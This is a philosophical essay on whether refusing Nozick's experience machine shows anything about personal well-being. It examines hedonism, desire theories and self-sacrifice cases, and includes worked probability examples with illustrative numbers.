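# Does refusing the experience machine show anything about personal well-being?

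## What is the experience machine, and what is it meant to show?

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person whatever experiences she likes, for as long as she lives, while her body floats in a tank. In *The Experience Machine*, a section of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would plug in. He expected them to refuse, and most people do. Philosophers have usually read the refusal as evidence about well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. They reason that if people turn down a lifetime of wonderful experiences, there must be more to a person's good than the way her life feels.

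For some decades, many philosophers treated that inference almost as a proof. Its main target is hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals routinely presented hedonism as false based on this one case, and the philosopher Dan Weijers counted twenty-eight scholars who had written that the case refutes it. Since about 2010, specialists have become much less sure. One reason for doubt is that a person might refuse the machine for the sake of her children, or of truth, and still think she would be better off inside it.

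### Nozick's two descriptions

In the 1974 description, you float in a tank while "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate your brain through electrodes so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. To ease any worry about choosing badly, businesses have researched many other people's lives and offer you a large library of experiences. You choose two years' worth at a time, then come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are in the tank, you don't know you are there and believe that everything is really happening.

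In 1974, Nozick asked about plugging in "for life", with each programme lasting two years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly describes this as an offer of two years. Some of the people Weijers surveyed said they would refuse because coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist can agree that a depressing interruption counts against the machine, so this answer is not evidence that anything besides experience matters.

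Nozick refined the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). He removed the scheduled breaks, so the question is whether to enter for the rest of your life. Once inside, you will not remember having entered, so knowing where you are cannot spoil your pleasures. An optional random device adds uncertainty. Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy now provide the machines.

Both versions stipulate that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help them. In 1974 Nozick also told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines. He evidently wanted to rule out duty and kindness as reasons for refusing, though whether a stipulation can do that is disputed.

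In the later text, Nozick also gives instructions for answering. Readers should decide whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, rather than compare it with a life of torture. They should set aside whether anyone could build such a machine, whether they can know that they are not already in one, and whether the experiences inside make up a real world of their own. They should not work out their answer from a theory they already hold, since the case is meant to test the theory. Readers who would plug in should also notice whether their first impulse was to refuse. This last instruction is less neutral than the others, because Nozick invites people who would plug in to suspect that a theory persuaded them and makes no matching request of people who would refuse.

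In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons for refusing:

- We want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor unkind, and Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- The machine confines us to a reality that people have constructed, with no actual contact with anything deeper.

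He then imagined further machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He was disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, and he suggested that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

Nozick's 1989 discussion rests mostly on that contact, and its most effective example doesn't involve a machine. He described a contented man who never finds out that his critics and friends only pretend to admire his art, that his apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and that his apparently loving children detest him. Nozick wrote that few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however happy it felt from the inside. He also considered a machine that lets everyone you care about share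 the same illusion, and thought it perhaps less objectionable than a solitary one, but still objectionable.

### Good for whom?

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare, is what is "good for" a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*. Philosophers say that something has prudential value when it adds to a particular person's well-being. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, narrows the topic further to what is good for a person in itself, not because of its effects. Regular exercise, for example, may well make your life go better, but only through its effects.

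Lives and actions can be good in other ways. Suppose you give money to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and its effects may be good for the people who receive it. It may also be good for you, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would be a different fact from its being morally good. Aesthetic value is different from both. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, a life can have what Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, calls "a kind of dark beauty" without going well for the person living it.

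Perfectionist value is harder to distinguish from well-being. It is the value a life has by developing what is central to human nature, whether or not this benefits the person. Suppose a chess player trains ten hours a day for twenty years, develops her powers of reasoning as far as she can, and ends up poor, tired and lonely. Her life is in some way magnificent, but one may still doubt that it was good for her. In *Well-Being and Virtue* (2007), Haybron gives the example of Angela, a diplomat who could retire early but takes on another demanding assignment because the stakes are high. She serves admirably, retires six years later, and has five agreeable years before a stroke kills her. Haybron thinks that the assignment made her life more excellent, but that retiring early would have been better for her. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition resist separating the two in this way, because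 they hold that excellence is at least part of well-being.

Some philosophers do not accept that "good for" marks a separate kind of value. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that if I call pleasure good for me, I can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumes what Moore needed to prove, that plain "good" is the only evaluative notion we need. Thomas Hurka revived the challenge in 2021. If Moore was right, a judgement about one's own good has nothing to be about, so the debate over the machine proceeds on the assumption that he was wrong.

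### What well-being might consist in

Most philosophers still divide theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire and objective list theories, as Parfit (1984) did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*.

In the simplest form of hedonism, as Heathwood sets it out, the value of a pleasure and the disvalue of a pain depend on how intense they are and how long they last. The value of a life for the person who lives it is the total value of its pleasures minus the total disvalue of its pains.

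Hedonism is one kind of mental state theory, which is any theory on which only a person's mental states directly affect her well-being. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, calls such views experientialism. Other mental state theories can explain cases that are difficult for simple hedonism. In his final illness, Freud refused painkillers because they dulled his thoughts, and he preferred to think in torment. If that choice was good for him, it poses a problem for simple hedonism. But thinking is a mental state too, so a theorist who counts clear thought among the valuable experiences can accept that Freud's choice was good for him. Mental state theorists can also agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes your life go better, but they hold that it does so only through its effects on your mind.

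On a desire theory, a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants, whether or not she knows she has got it or feels satisfied. On an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Typical goods on the list are knowledge, friendship and achievement. Some people also hold perfectionism as a theory of well-being, on which developing our nature is what fundamentally benefits us.

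The theories disagree about a woman in the tank who believes that she has just finished a great novel. For the hedonist, her delight adds exactly as much to her well-being as a real novelist's equal delight adds to his. A desire theorist will object that she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. An objective list theorist who counts achievement as a good will also object that she hasn't written a novel, and would do so even if she had never cared about achieving anything.

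### The standard argument

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, puts the case against hedonism in three lines:

1. A person would not be best off in the machine.
2. If hedonism is true, it follows that she would be best off there.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

If hedonism is true, a life's value to the person who lives it is its pleasure minus its pain. The machine can supply as much pleasure and as little pain as anyone could have, so no life outside it can be better for that person. Hawkins allows that an extraordinarily lucky real life might be equally good, but adds that the machine is so much more dependable that anyone considering only her own good should still choose it. Because the machine can produce any mental state, the same reasoning applies to every mental state theory of well-being. If the argument works, it therefore refutes all such theories, while objections like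 the Freud example challenge only hedonism.

A few philosophers deny the entailment. Fred Feldman, himself a hedonist, has proposed that pleasures taken in true things add more to well-being than pleasures taken in false ones, so most machine pleasures would add less. But this makes a person's good depend on facts outside her mind, which is what Nozick's readers wanted hedonists to admit. Lin (2015) notes in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that other philosophers doubt whether the resulting view is still hedonism. Another proposal takes the remark about suicide literally. If the machine has to erase your memory of choosing it, perhaps you do not survive the erasure and so enjoy none of the pleasures. Bramble answers that someone could plug you in while you slept, with no memory to erase, and that this still would not seem best for you.

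The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that plugging in would not be best for one. This claim is modest. As Hawkins stresses, it does not imply that life in the machine is bad, and someone who accepts it can consistently advise a homeless orphan with no prospects to plug in. Nor is it a claim about what anyone would choose. On Bramble's reading, Nozick gave no argument for it, but relied on readers to find it obvious and used the question of whether they would plug in only to prompt the thought.

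It is less certain than the textbooks suggest that Nozick had that thought in mind in 1974. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, observes that the passage never mentions welfare or well-being, and compares it to a Rorschach test because different readers find different arguments in it. Nozick wrote there about what matters to us and what we want. He also ended the passage by warning that nobody may yet assume that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them, which is an odd way to end a refutation of a theory of human well-being. Bramble replies by pointing to the 1989 text, where Nozick called plugging in a question of value and asked about the very best life. That only partly supports the textbook reading, because "the best life" can mean the life that is best for the person who lives it or the life that is best all things considered.

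Nozick did not limit his question to your own well-being, and people care about much else. Someone who refuses the machine may therefore be reporting a judgement about her own good or about everything she cares about. Later writers have often added the limit themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows "Would you plug in?" with a second question, whether it would be wise to do so as far as your own well-being is concerned. Heathwood asks which life you would prefer "just taking yourself into account".

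## Does refusing the machine imply that it would be bad for you?

Refusing the machine does not by itself imply that it would be bad for you. Someone who refuses evidently cares about something the machine cannot give her, but plugging in might still be best for her. People want things that do them no good, and sometimes things that leave them worse off. An argument from refusal to a conclusion about well-being therefore needs a further premise connecting the two. Even then, it would follow only that some other life is better for her, not that life in the machine would be bad for her.

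### Two meanings of "matters"

*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) argues that Nozick seems to need no further premise only because "matters" can mean either that someone cares about a thing or that it contributes to her well-being. Someone who says it matters to her whether it rains today probably means only that she has hopes that depend on the weather. If she says that philosophy is all that matters in life, she may mean that a person's life goes well only to the extent that it contains philosophy.

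Silverstein finds three steps in Nozick's 1989 text:

1. We care about things besides how our lives feel from the inside.
2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters about it.
3. So there is more to a good life than feeling happy, which Silverstein takes to mean that happiness is not the only thing good for a person in itself.

He accepts the first step. He considers whether people refuse only because they fear a breakdown or dread the moments before someone flips the switch, and he rejects both explanations. A trial run could relieve the fear of a breakdown. The dread supports Nozick's argument, since a person who wanted only pleasant experiences would have no reason to feel it.

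The second step follows from the first if "matters" means "is something we care about", because it then restates the first. The third step follows from the second if "matters about a life" means "makes it go well for the person living it". But neither meaning supports both inferences, so the argument doesn't reach its third step on either one. One could repair it by assuming that whatever people care about is good for them, but a hedonist denies this.

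Nozick's wording does make it easy to move from what we care about to what is good for us. Within a page, he asks whether only our feelings matter "to us" and whether all that matters "about a life" is how it feels. But Nozick wrote that there is more to life than feeling happy, and Silverstein's third step inserts the words "a good" before "life". In the original, the sentence stands between two others about what we care about, so a reader could easily take it as another remark of that kind. Nozick may have avoided the fallacy there by never drawing the conclusion. The many readers who did draw it, and who cited the case as a refutation of hedonism, still have to answer the charge.

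Even a careful summary can easily slide from what we would choose to what is good for us. Kraut (2024), in a Tanner Lecture, summarizes Nozick's main claim as that we would not choose to live in the machine, and adds "and should not" in parentheses. He continues that it is better for us to live our lives in contact with a reality beyond our own brains. The first claim is a prediction, the second is about what we have reason to do, and the third sounds like a claim about well-being but is ambiguous. "It is better for us to leave at noon" can mean that leaving at noon would benefit us, or just that our leaving at noon would be better, perhaps for the hosts.

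### Can wanting be a guide to well-being?

The most direct way to get from refusing the machine to its being bad for you is to say that well-being consists in getting what you want. Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that the thought experiment presupposes this theory and so cannot support any account of well-being. Silverstein points out that most philosophers who use the machine against hedonism also reject the simple version of the desire theory. He therefore looks for a connection they could accept, on which our desires are reliable evidence of what is good for us but do not make it good.

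His first candidate is that whatever nearly everyone wants is good for people in itself. Most people would refuse the machine because they want to stay in touch with reality, so contact with reality would count as good in itself. But nearly everyone also wants wealth, and some people live good lives without it. As Silverstein states it, this example is a little hasty. It shows that wealth isn't necessary for a good life, but the same may be true of things that are good for us in themselves, such as friendship or music. He goes on to make the better objection that people want wealth for what it gets them, and a desire of that kind is no evidence of what is good in itself.

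The second candidate leaves out such cases. It counts only what nearly everyone wants for its own sake, and most people do seem to want contact with reality in that way. Silverstein objects by describing an imaginary world in which tobacco companies have laced their cigarettes with an extremely addictive chemical, and almost everyone is addicted. People crave cigarettes for no further purpose, don't enjoy smoking them, neglect the rest of their lives and are unhappy as a result. They refuse a proven cure because all they want is another cigarette. The proposed test implies that smoking is the only thing that is good in itself for these people.

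Silverstein's example refutes the principle as stated. Under the principle, near-universal desires of this kind are conclusive evidence of what is good for us, so one clear exception is enough to refute it, and it is very hard to believe that joyless smoking is what makes these lives go well. Silverstein needs a whole world of addicts because the principle covers only desires that nearly everyone has. Someone might object that such a world is impossible, since satisfying a desire always brings some pleasure. He answers that if the two were so closely tied, hedonism and the desire theory would start to merge, which would not help anyone trying to refute hedonism.

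The example counts much less against the weaker claim that such desires are some evidence of what is good for us. Silverstein himself accepts that claim. He calls our desires fallible indicators and agrees that any search for well-being has to begin with them. The addicts' craving is also an unusually bad indicator, because it comes from a chemical and the addicts don't understand it or see anything in smoking that makes it worth wanting. Nozick, by contrast, could say what he thought the machine lacked. A critic of hedonism can therefore trust only desires that rest on some apparent merit in their object, and the addicts are not a counterexample to that rule. Silverstein argues separately that the desire for reality also has a suspect origin, and he needs that argument because the cigarette example alone doesn't discredit the desire.

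He suggests that we become less confident in the link between desire and well-being when satisfying a desire never brings any happiness. Another difficulty with this lesson is that his example, smoking, looks worthless anyway. Suppose instead that everyone had a joyless craving to understand how stars form, and came to understand it. I doubt that as many readers would be sure these people had gained nothing.

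 The smoking case may owe most of its force to the cigarettes.

### The stamp collector

Kawall had found the same gap a year earlier in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing* (1999), where he defended mental state theories against the philosophers James Griffin and Will Kymlicka. Griffin had observed that a person who wants to accomplish something with his life does not just want a sense of accomplishment. Kymlicka had observed that we want to write poetry, not just to have the experience of writing it. Both took this to be a problem for mental state theories.

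Kawall agrees with the observations but denies that they are a problem. A mental state theorist has a view about what makes our lives go better for us, but she need not have one about what we may value or why we value it. Kawall's example is a stamp collector who is delighted to find a rare Penny Black. The collector may value both the stamp and completing his collection for their own sakes. The hobby could still benefit him only through its effects on his mind, such as the pleasure he takes in his finds, the patience he develops and the goals it gives him.

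Kawall describes his opponents as arguing that because we refuse to give up our commitments for better mental states, we value more than our mental states, and so there is more to our well-being than our mental states. He accepts the inference about what we value but rejects the conclusion about well-being. Almost everyone believes that people can value more than their own good. A scientist may give up many valuable experiences for the sake of a theory, and we don't usually conclude that she must have been better off for it. People could likewise value contact with reality enough to give up some of their own well-being for it.

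This shows that a mental state theorist can accept everything Nozick's readers report about their values, but not that her theory is true. Suppose the Penny Black is a forgery and the collector never finds out. On Kawall's view, he is no worse off than if it had been genuine. A critic who finds that incredible can object without inferring that something is good for us from the fact that we value it.

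Kawall's theory is also broader than hedonism, because he counts character traits among mental states. Nozick thought that a person who had floated in the tank for years would have no character. If Nozick was right, someone who held Kawall's theory could agree that plugging in would be a loss to that person, but a hedonist could agree only if lacking those traits also reduced the person's pleasure.

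### Asking about well-being directly

Nozick anticipated part of this objection. In 1989 he denied that he was faulting the machine simply for failing to give us what we desire. He held that connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore does not need the premise that wanting something makes it good for us. But he does not say what sort of importance he means. An ancient forest may be important whether or not anyone wants it to survive, and its importance need not consist in being good for anyone in particular.

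Bramble offers a more complete reply. On his reading, the question of whether we would plug in is only a prompt, so we could skip it and ask directly whether plugging in seems best for someone, whether oneself, a loved one or a stranger. The argument then starts from a judgement about well-being and doesn't need to infer one from a desire. Bramble adds that he finds the judgement highly intuitive even though he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. If he is right about himself, his judgement can't simply be an expression of that desire. Lin likewise prefers to appeal directly to judgements about welfare, and observes that Silverstein considers only a version of the argument based on our desires.

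This answers the charge that the argument uses "matters" in two senses, but it also means the refusal is no longer evidence. Bramble himself calls the question of what we would choose a dispensable part of the objection. A woman who says "I would refuse, though I'd be better off inside" then gives the hedonist's critic no support. Even if a large majority refused, that would not support the critic unless they also judged that plugging in would be worse for them.

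Whether Nozick intended the argument Bramble attributes to him is a separate dispute. Feldman thinks the 1974 section looks like a speculative digression from the book's main argument. He reads its talk of what matters to us as a psychological claim about what we value, and judges the argument about well-being possibly interesting but "definitely not in the text". Bramble points to the 1989 text and to Feldman's own concessions that Nozick's later remarks tend to support the well-being reading, that "matters to us" might mean "is good for us", and that the other arguments one could find in the passage are bad. Bramble concludes that the well-being reading is the more charitable one.

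Feldman seems to have the better case on the 1974 text. Nozick's summary there is that we learn that something besides experience matters to us by realising that we would not use the machine. That is a sensible inference about psychology, because what people would turn down is good evidence of what they care about. As an argument about well-being, it has the gap that Silverstein and Kawall identified. A charitable reader can therefore favour Feldman's reading too, since it gives Nozick a modest conclusion that his evidence supports. Bramble's reading fits the 1989 text better, though "the best life" is ambiguous there.

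### Refusal as evidence

A critic of hedonism can treat the refusal as something to explain rather than as proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most convincing form of the argument. Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten developed it in 2013 as two linked inferences, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out line by line. It starts from the claim that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others and even though the machine offers much better experiences.

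- The best explanation of that preference is that reality matters to these people for its own sake.
- The best explanation of its mattering to them is that reality has prudential value in itself.

If hedonism is true, only pleasure has prudential value in itself, so anyone who accepts both explanations has reason to think hedonism false.

The second inference also moves from one of Silverstein's two meanings to the other, but here the move is an explicit hypothesis. There are rival explanations: reality might matter to people because it has moral, aesthetic or perfectionist value, or because they have acquired the habit of caring about it. The Internet Encyclopedia first describes the inference as running from "reality matters to most people" to "reality is valuable", and only afterwards adds the word "prudentially". The inference is fairly plausible without that word. Adding it rules out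 several of the rival explanations and needs a separate defence.

How strongly refusal supports the hypothesis that contact with reality is good for people depends on how likely they would be to refuse if the hypothesis were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 in every 100 people would refuse whether or not contact with reality is good for them. Most of the 80 have a reason other than their own good, such as duty or a love of truth. The other 20 consider only their own good. If contact with reality is good for them, half of these 20 notice and refuse, so 90 people refuse in all. If it isn't, all 20 plug in, and 80 people refuse.

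The probability of refusal is then 0.9 if contact with reality is good for us and 0.8 if it is not. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and then learned that one randomly chosen person had refused, should put the probability that reality is good for us at

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 53 per cent.

She started at 50 per cent, so she has learned very little. The refusal tells her more as the other motives become rarer, if half of the people without them would still notice the loss:

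| People with another motive for refusing | Chance of refusal if reality is good for us | Chance of refusal if it is not | Probability that reality is good for us, after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 85% |

Refusals become less common towards the bottom of the table, but each one is better evidence, so a high rate of refusal does not show that the argument is strong. In the top row, a person willing to plug in is more informative than one who refuses, because her answer lowers the probability from 50 to about 33 per cent.

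According to the Internet Encyclopedia, 84 per cent of the people Weijers asked about Nozick's 1974 case refused, as did 71 per cent of those whom Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked about a shorter version. But a large number of refusals can make up for the weakness of each as evidence only if we know the two probabilities quite precisely. If the figures in the top row are right and 100 people answer independently, 84 refusals would lower the probability that reality is good for us to about 23 per cent, because 84 is closer to the 80 we would expect if it is not. With 87 refusals, the probability would rise to about 77 per cent. Nobody knows the true probabilities accurately enough to draw opposite conclusions from a difference of three answers.

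The example also favors the critic of hedonism by assuming that people who consider only their own good never refuse by mistake. If some of them wrongly thought reality was good for them, the figures in the third column would go up and each refusal would be weaker evidence.

Nozick's stipulation that everyone else can plug in too seems meant to remove one motive for refusing. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, warns that our intuitions do not always respond to stipulation. She is concerned with practical reasons for refusing that a hedonist would share, and she recommends filling in concrete details that would make those reasons irrelevant, after which the machine may seem less repellent. The same caution applies to a father who reads that his children no longer need him but still answers as if they did.

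## If well-being is getting what you want, does refusal settle the matter?

On the simplest desire theory, refusal does settle the matter. The theory says that your well-being consists in getting what you want. Suppose you want to live in contact with the real world more than you want all the pleasures the machine could give you. You would not get that contact in the machine, so plugging in would be worse for you than staying out, even though you would never find out. Because wanting something is what makes it good for you on this theory, the argument doesn't need to treat your wants as evidence of what is good for you.

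Desire theorists usually deal with mistaken desires by counting what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Thomas Schwartz, in an essay in *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (edited by Miller and Williams, 1982), imagines a man, Ignatz, who doesn't want anyone to push him aside, because he hasn't noticed the safe falling towards him. Respecting that wish would do him no good. People who refuse the machine seem to know the relevant facts, since Nozick told them what it does. If the theory is right, their refusal shows that plugging in would be worse for them.

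The trouble is that the same reasoning applies to every informed choice, including the choices people make at their own expense.

### What happens to self-sacrifice

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) argued that such a theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. A person who sacrifices himself acts voluntarily, knows what he will lose, and ends up worse off than he could have been. Overvold reasoned that a person who acts voluntarily does what he most wants to do. If he also knows what he will lose, he does what he most wants with full information, which on the desire theory is what is best for him. So he cannot end up worse off. The argument also applies to someone who acts from duty, because Overvold used "want" for any motive.

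Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons get their education and have happy lives. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) adds that, had the father lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life, and that he knew this when he chose. He plainly gave up a good life for his sons, yet the theory that well-being is getting what you want implies that he did what was best for himself.

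Kawall gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. We would naturally say that the soldier gave up his own well-being for theirs. Someone might object that he gained in a way, since he achieved something he valued. Kawall replies that we admire the soldier because he gave something up, and that the act would be merely prudent if it were in his interest.

Some apparent sacrifices may be prudent. Heathwood considers a donor who would feel so guilty about keeping her money that she is better off giving it away, and he thinks we shouldn't call her gift a literal sacrifice. But that verdict depends on how bad the guilt would be. On the simple desire theory, the amount of guilt doesn't matter, because an informed person can never choose what is worse for her.

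Suppose a mother refuses the machine because her daughter needs her, even though she believes she would be better off inside. On the simple theory, she is mistaken, because her informed preference for staying outside makes staying outside best for her. Refusal settles the question on this theory only because the theory rules out anyone refusing when entering would be better for them, and whether people do that is exactly what hedonists and their critics disagree about.

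### A stranger's recovery

Parfit raised a different difficulty. In his example, you meet a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and later he is cured without your knowing. If all your desires count towards your well-being, his cure makes your life go better, which Parfit found implausible.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, changes the story so that you still want the stranger to recover and someone tells you when he does. You would presumably be pleased, and the pleasure may be good for you. It is still hard to believe that his recovery benefits you beyond that pleasure, so your ignorance in the original story is not the main problem.

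Parfit's remedy was to count only a person's desires about her own life, a view he called the Success Theory. He tested it on an exile who can't communicate with his children. If the exile simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory. But suppose he worked hard to give them a good start, and one of them is unemployable because he chose the wrong education. Then he has failed at something he was trying to do with his own life, and this is bad for him even though he never hears of it.

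The exile could argue that the avalanche does affect his well-being, because he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit answers that this is not really a desire about the exile's own life. He compares it to a case in which he cuts his cheek while shaving. It then becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. The comparison is persuasive, but it gives us no rule for harder cases.

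### Which wants are about oneself?

Overvold did offer a rule. An act is in a person's self-interest if and only if it is the act he would most want to perform if

- he were fully aware of all the features and outcomes of the acts open to him at the time, and
- his choice were motivated only by his rational desires and aversions for features and outcomes which, as a matter of logic, can obtain at a time *t* only if he exists at *t*.

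My wish to avoid pain at noon counts toward my well-being because I can't be in pain then unless I exist then. My wish for a stranger's recovery doesn't count, since he can be healthy at noon whether I exist or not. The father's desire for his sons' education doesn't count either, so he can do what he most wants while knowingly giving up what would be best for himself.

The rule is too easy to get round, as Overvold saw. A man may want his wife to be happy, which doesn't require his existence, but he may also want to make her happy, which does. Almost any desire can be reworded in this way. In his essay for Miller and Williams, Overvold therefore added that the person must want the thing because of his own part in it. The test is what he would want if he had no desires for things that don't involve him. If the husband would then lose interest in making his wife happy, his wish to do so was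 really a wish for her happiness and doesn't count towards his good. If his motives are mixed, the wish counts only to the extent that it would remain.

Here is how four ordinary wants fare, for a woman who is deciding about the machine:

| What she wants | Would the machine frustrate it? | Does it require her to exist at the time? | Does it count once Overvold asks why she wants it? |
|---|---|---|---|
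| That I write a novel | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far as she wants to be the one who writes it |
| That good novels exist | Only if others won't write them | No | No |
| That someone cares for my daughter | Only if nobody else will | No | No |
| That I am the one who cares for her | Yes | Yes | Only so far as she would want this without wanting her daughter to do well |

The restriction entirely excludes two of her wants, but entering the machine may well not frustrate those, since other people can write novels and look after children. Her wish to live in contact with reality still seems to count, because she can't be in contact with anything unless she exists. A desire theorist who accepts the restriction can therefore still say that the machine would deprive her of things that matter to her own good.

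He can no longer infer this from her refusal, because she may have refused for her daughter's sake, and that motive no longer counts. He needs to know whether she would still refuse if she cared only about things that involved herself, and few people can say confidently what they would choose then.

The last row of the table is also less clear than it looks. Suppose the mother wants to look after her daughter because she loves her. If we take away her wish for her daughter to do well, she may have no wish left to look after her. Then caring for her daughter adds nothing to her well-being except through its effects, such as the pleasure she takes in it. But a vainer mother, who mostly wants to be the one doing the caring, benefits directly, which seems the wrong way round.

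Duty raises the opposite problem. I can't do my duty without existing, so my wish to do it meets the condition about existence. Barrett, following the philosopher David Velleman, objects that doing my duty would then count as good for me even when it demands a terrible personal loss. On this view, Kawall's soldier may not have sacrificed himself if he acts because he wants to do his duty, but a soldier who acts only because he wants his comrades to live has sacrificed himself.

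Heathwood thinks the restriction leaves out too much. He asks how any theory could deny that, if what you want most tonight is for your team to win and it does, things went well for you in at least that respect. The example may favor his view, since a win also brings a fan pleasure. Richard Brandt, whose earlier definition of welfare was one of Overvold's targets, accepted the point about self-sacrifice. But in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he calls the restriction counterintuitive and rejects the desire theory as a whole.

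### Counting the desires within each life

Heathwood argues that a desire theorist can allow for self-sacrifice without restricting which desires count. He distinguishes two theories that are easy to confuse. On the first, one life is better for you than another if you prefer it, or would prefer it if you were fully informed. On the second, one life is better for you if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, with stronger desires counting for more. The second theory includes everything you would want later on, and gives no special weight to what you want when you choose.

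Overvold's father prefers the life in which he dies and his sons go to college. But the longer life would contain decades of satisfied desires, enough to outweigh his recurring regret that his sons didn't go. On the second theory, the longer life is better for him, and he knowingly gives it up.

Heathwood argues that someone could knowingly prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires. He imagines an evil genius who offers a benevolent woman two futures. In the first, she lives in luxury and wants to, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care that they do. Her desires would be far better satisfied in the first future, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

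This is a good defence against Overvold, but it breaks the link between refusal and well-being. If the father can prefer the life that is worse for him, so can someone who refuses the machine. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, which weight each desire by its strength:

| | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Plugging in | 90 | 50 | +40 |

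The desires that add up to 50 are for things she falsely believes she has, such as a finished novel and a loving husband. They are frustrated, although she never notices. Even so, the machine is better for her by 10, whatever she chose. If those desires had added up to 70, staying out would have been better by 10, and she would still have refused.

A desire theorist can't easily say both that refusal settles the matter and that the father made a real sacrifice. If the best life for you is the whole life you would prefer when informed, refusal settles the matter, but the father sacrificed nothing. His sacrifice is real if we instead count the desires within each life, but then refusal no longer settles it.

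Heathwood also considers a shorter sacrifice, in which there is no long future to lose. Alice would love to go dancing on Friday night but works in a soup kitchen instead because she thinks it right. Since she freely stays all evening, she may seem to get more of what she wants there than she would have at the disco. Heathwood objects that we should count the desires she would have had at the disco, not her present desires about it. Once there, she might have wanted very much to hear the next song. He doubts that she has given anything up if she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen.

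By the same rule, what you want now, from outside the tank, does not determine how well your desires would be satisfied once you were in it. The machine's designers could exploit this by supplying desires as well as experiences.

Parfit describes a similar case. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. You have an ample supply, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we just add up satisfied desires, the addiction makes your life go better, because the daily desires are much stronger than your regret at being an addict. A machine could do the same by making you crave one colour after another and showing you each one.

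Parfit concluded that we should count only what he called global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one considered as a whole. Most people have a global preference against the drug, and presumably against the colours too. But a desire theorist who counts only global preferences gives weight to what people prefer when they compare whole lives, so refusing the machine matters again. The problem of the father also returns, because his preference for an early death was about his life as a whole. Parfit avoids that problem only by also limiting the theory to desires about one's own life, and he then has to say which desires those are.

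An ordinary programme threatens the desire theory less than the colours do. A man in the tank who believes he is raising a son wants the boy to thrive, but this desire is frustrated because the boy doesn't exist. A programme that more closely resembles a full human life frustrates more of his desires.

### People who would not mind plugging in

So far the desire theorist has relied on people wanting things the machine can't supply. Bramble asks about people who say they wouldn't mind plugging in, or would welcome it. If such a person really doesn't care about contact with reality, or about real friends and accomplishments, a desire theorist seems to have to say that she loses nothing. Bramble thinks we tend to believe that she would still be missing something, and that her mistake is not just a failure to understand her own preferences. He suggests treating the machine as an objection to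 both hedonism and desire theories. Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg give two objections of their own to show that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for the desire theory.

Bramble's argument depends on whether things are good for us because we want them or whether we want them because they are good. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) propose that a theory is subjectivist if it lets attitudes that nothing warrants help to ground a person's well-being. A desire theorist can accept that description. He can say that a person who wants contact with reality is worse off without it, even if he finds no merit in such contact, but he then has no objection to a person who doesn't want it. Nozick, by contrast, thought that contact matters whether or not we want it.

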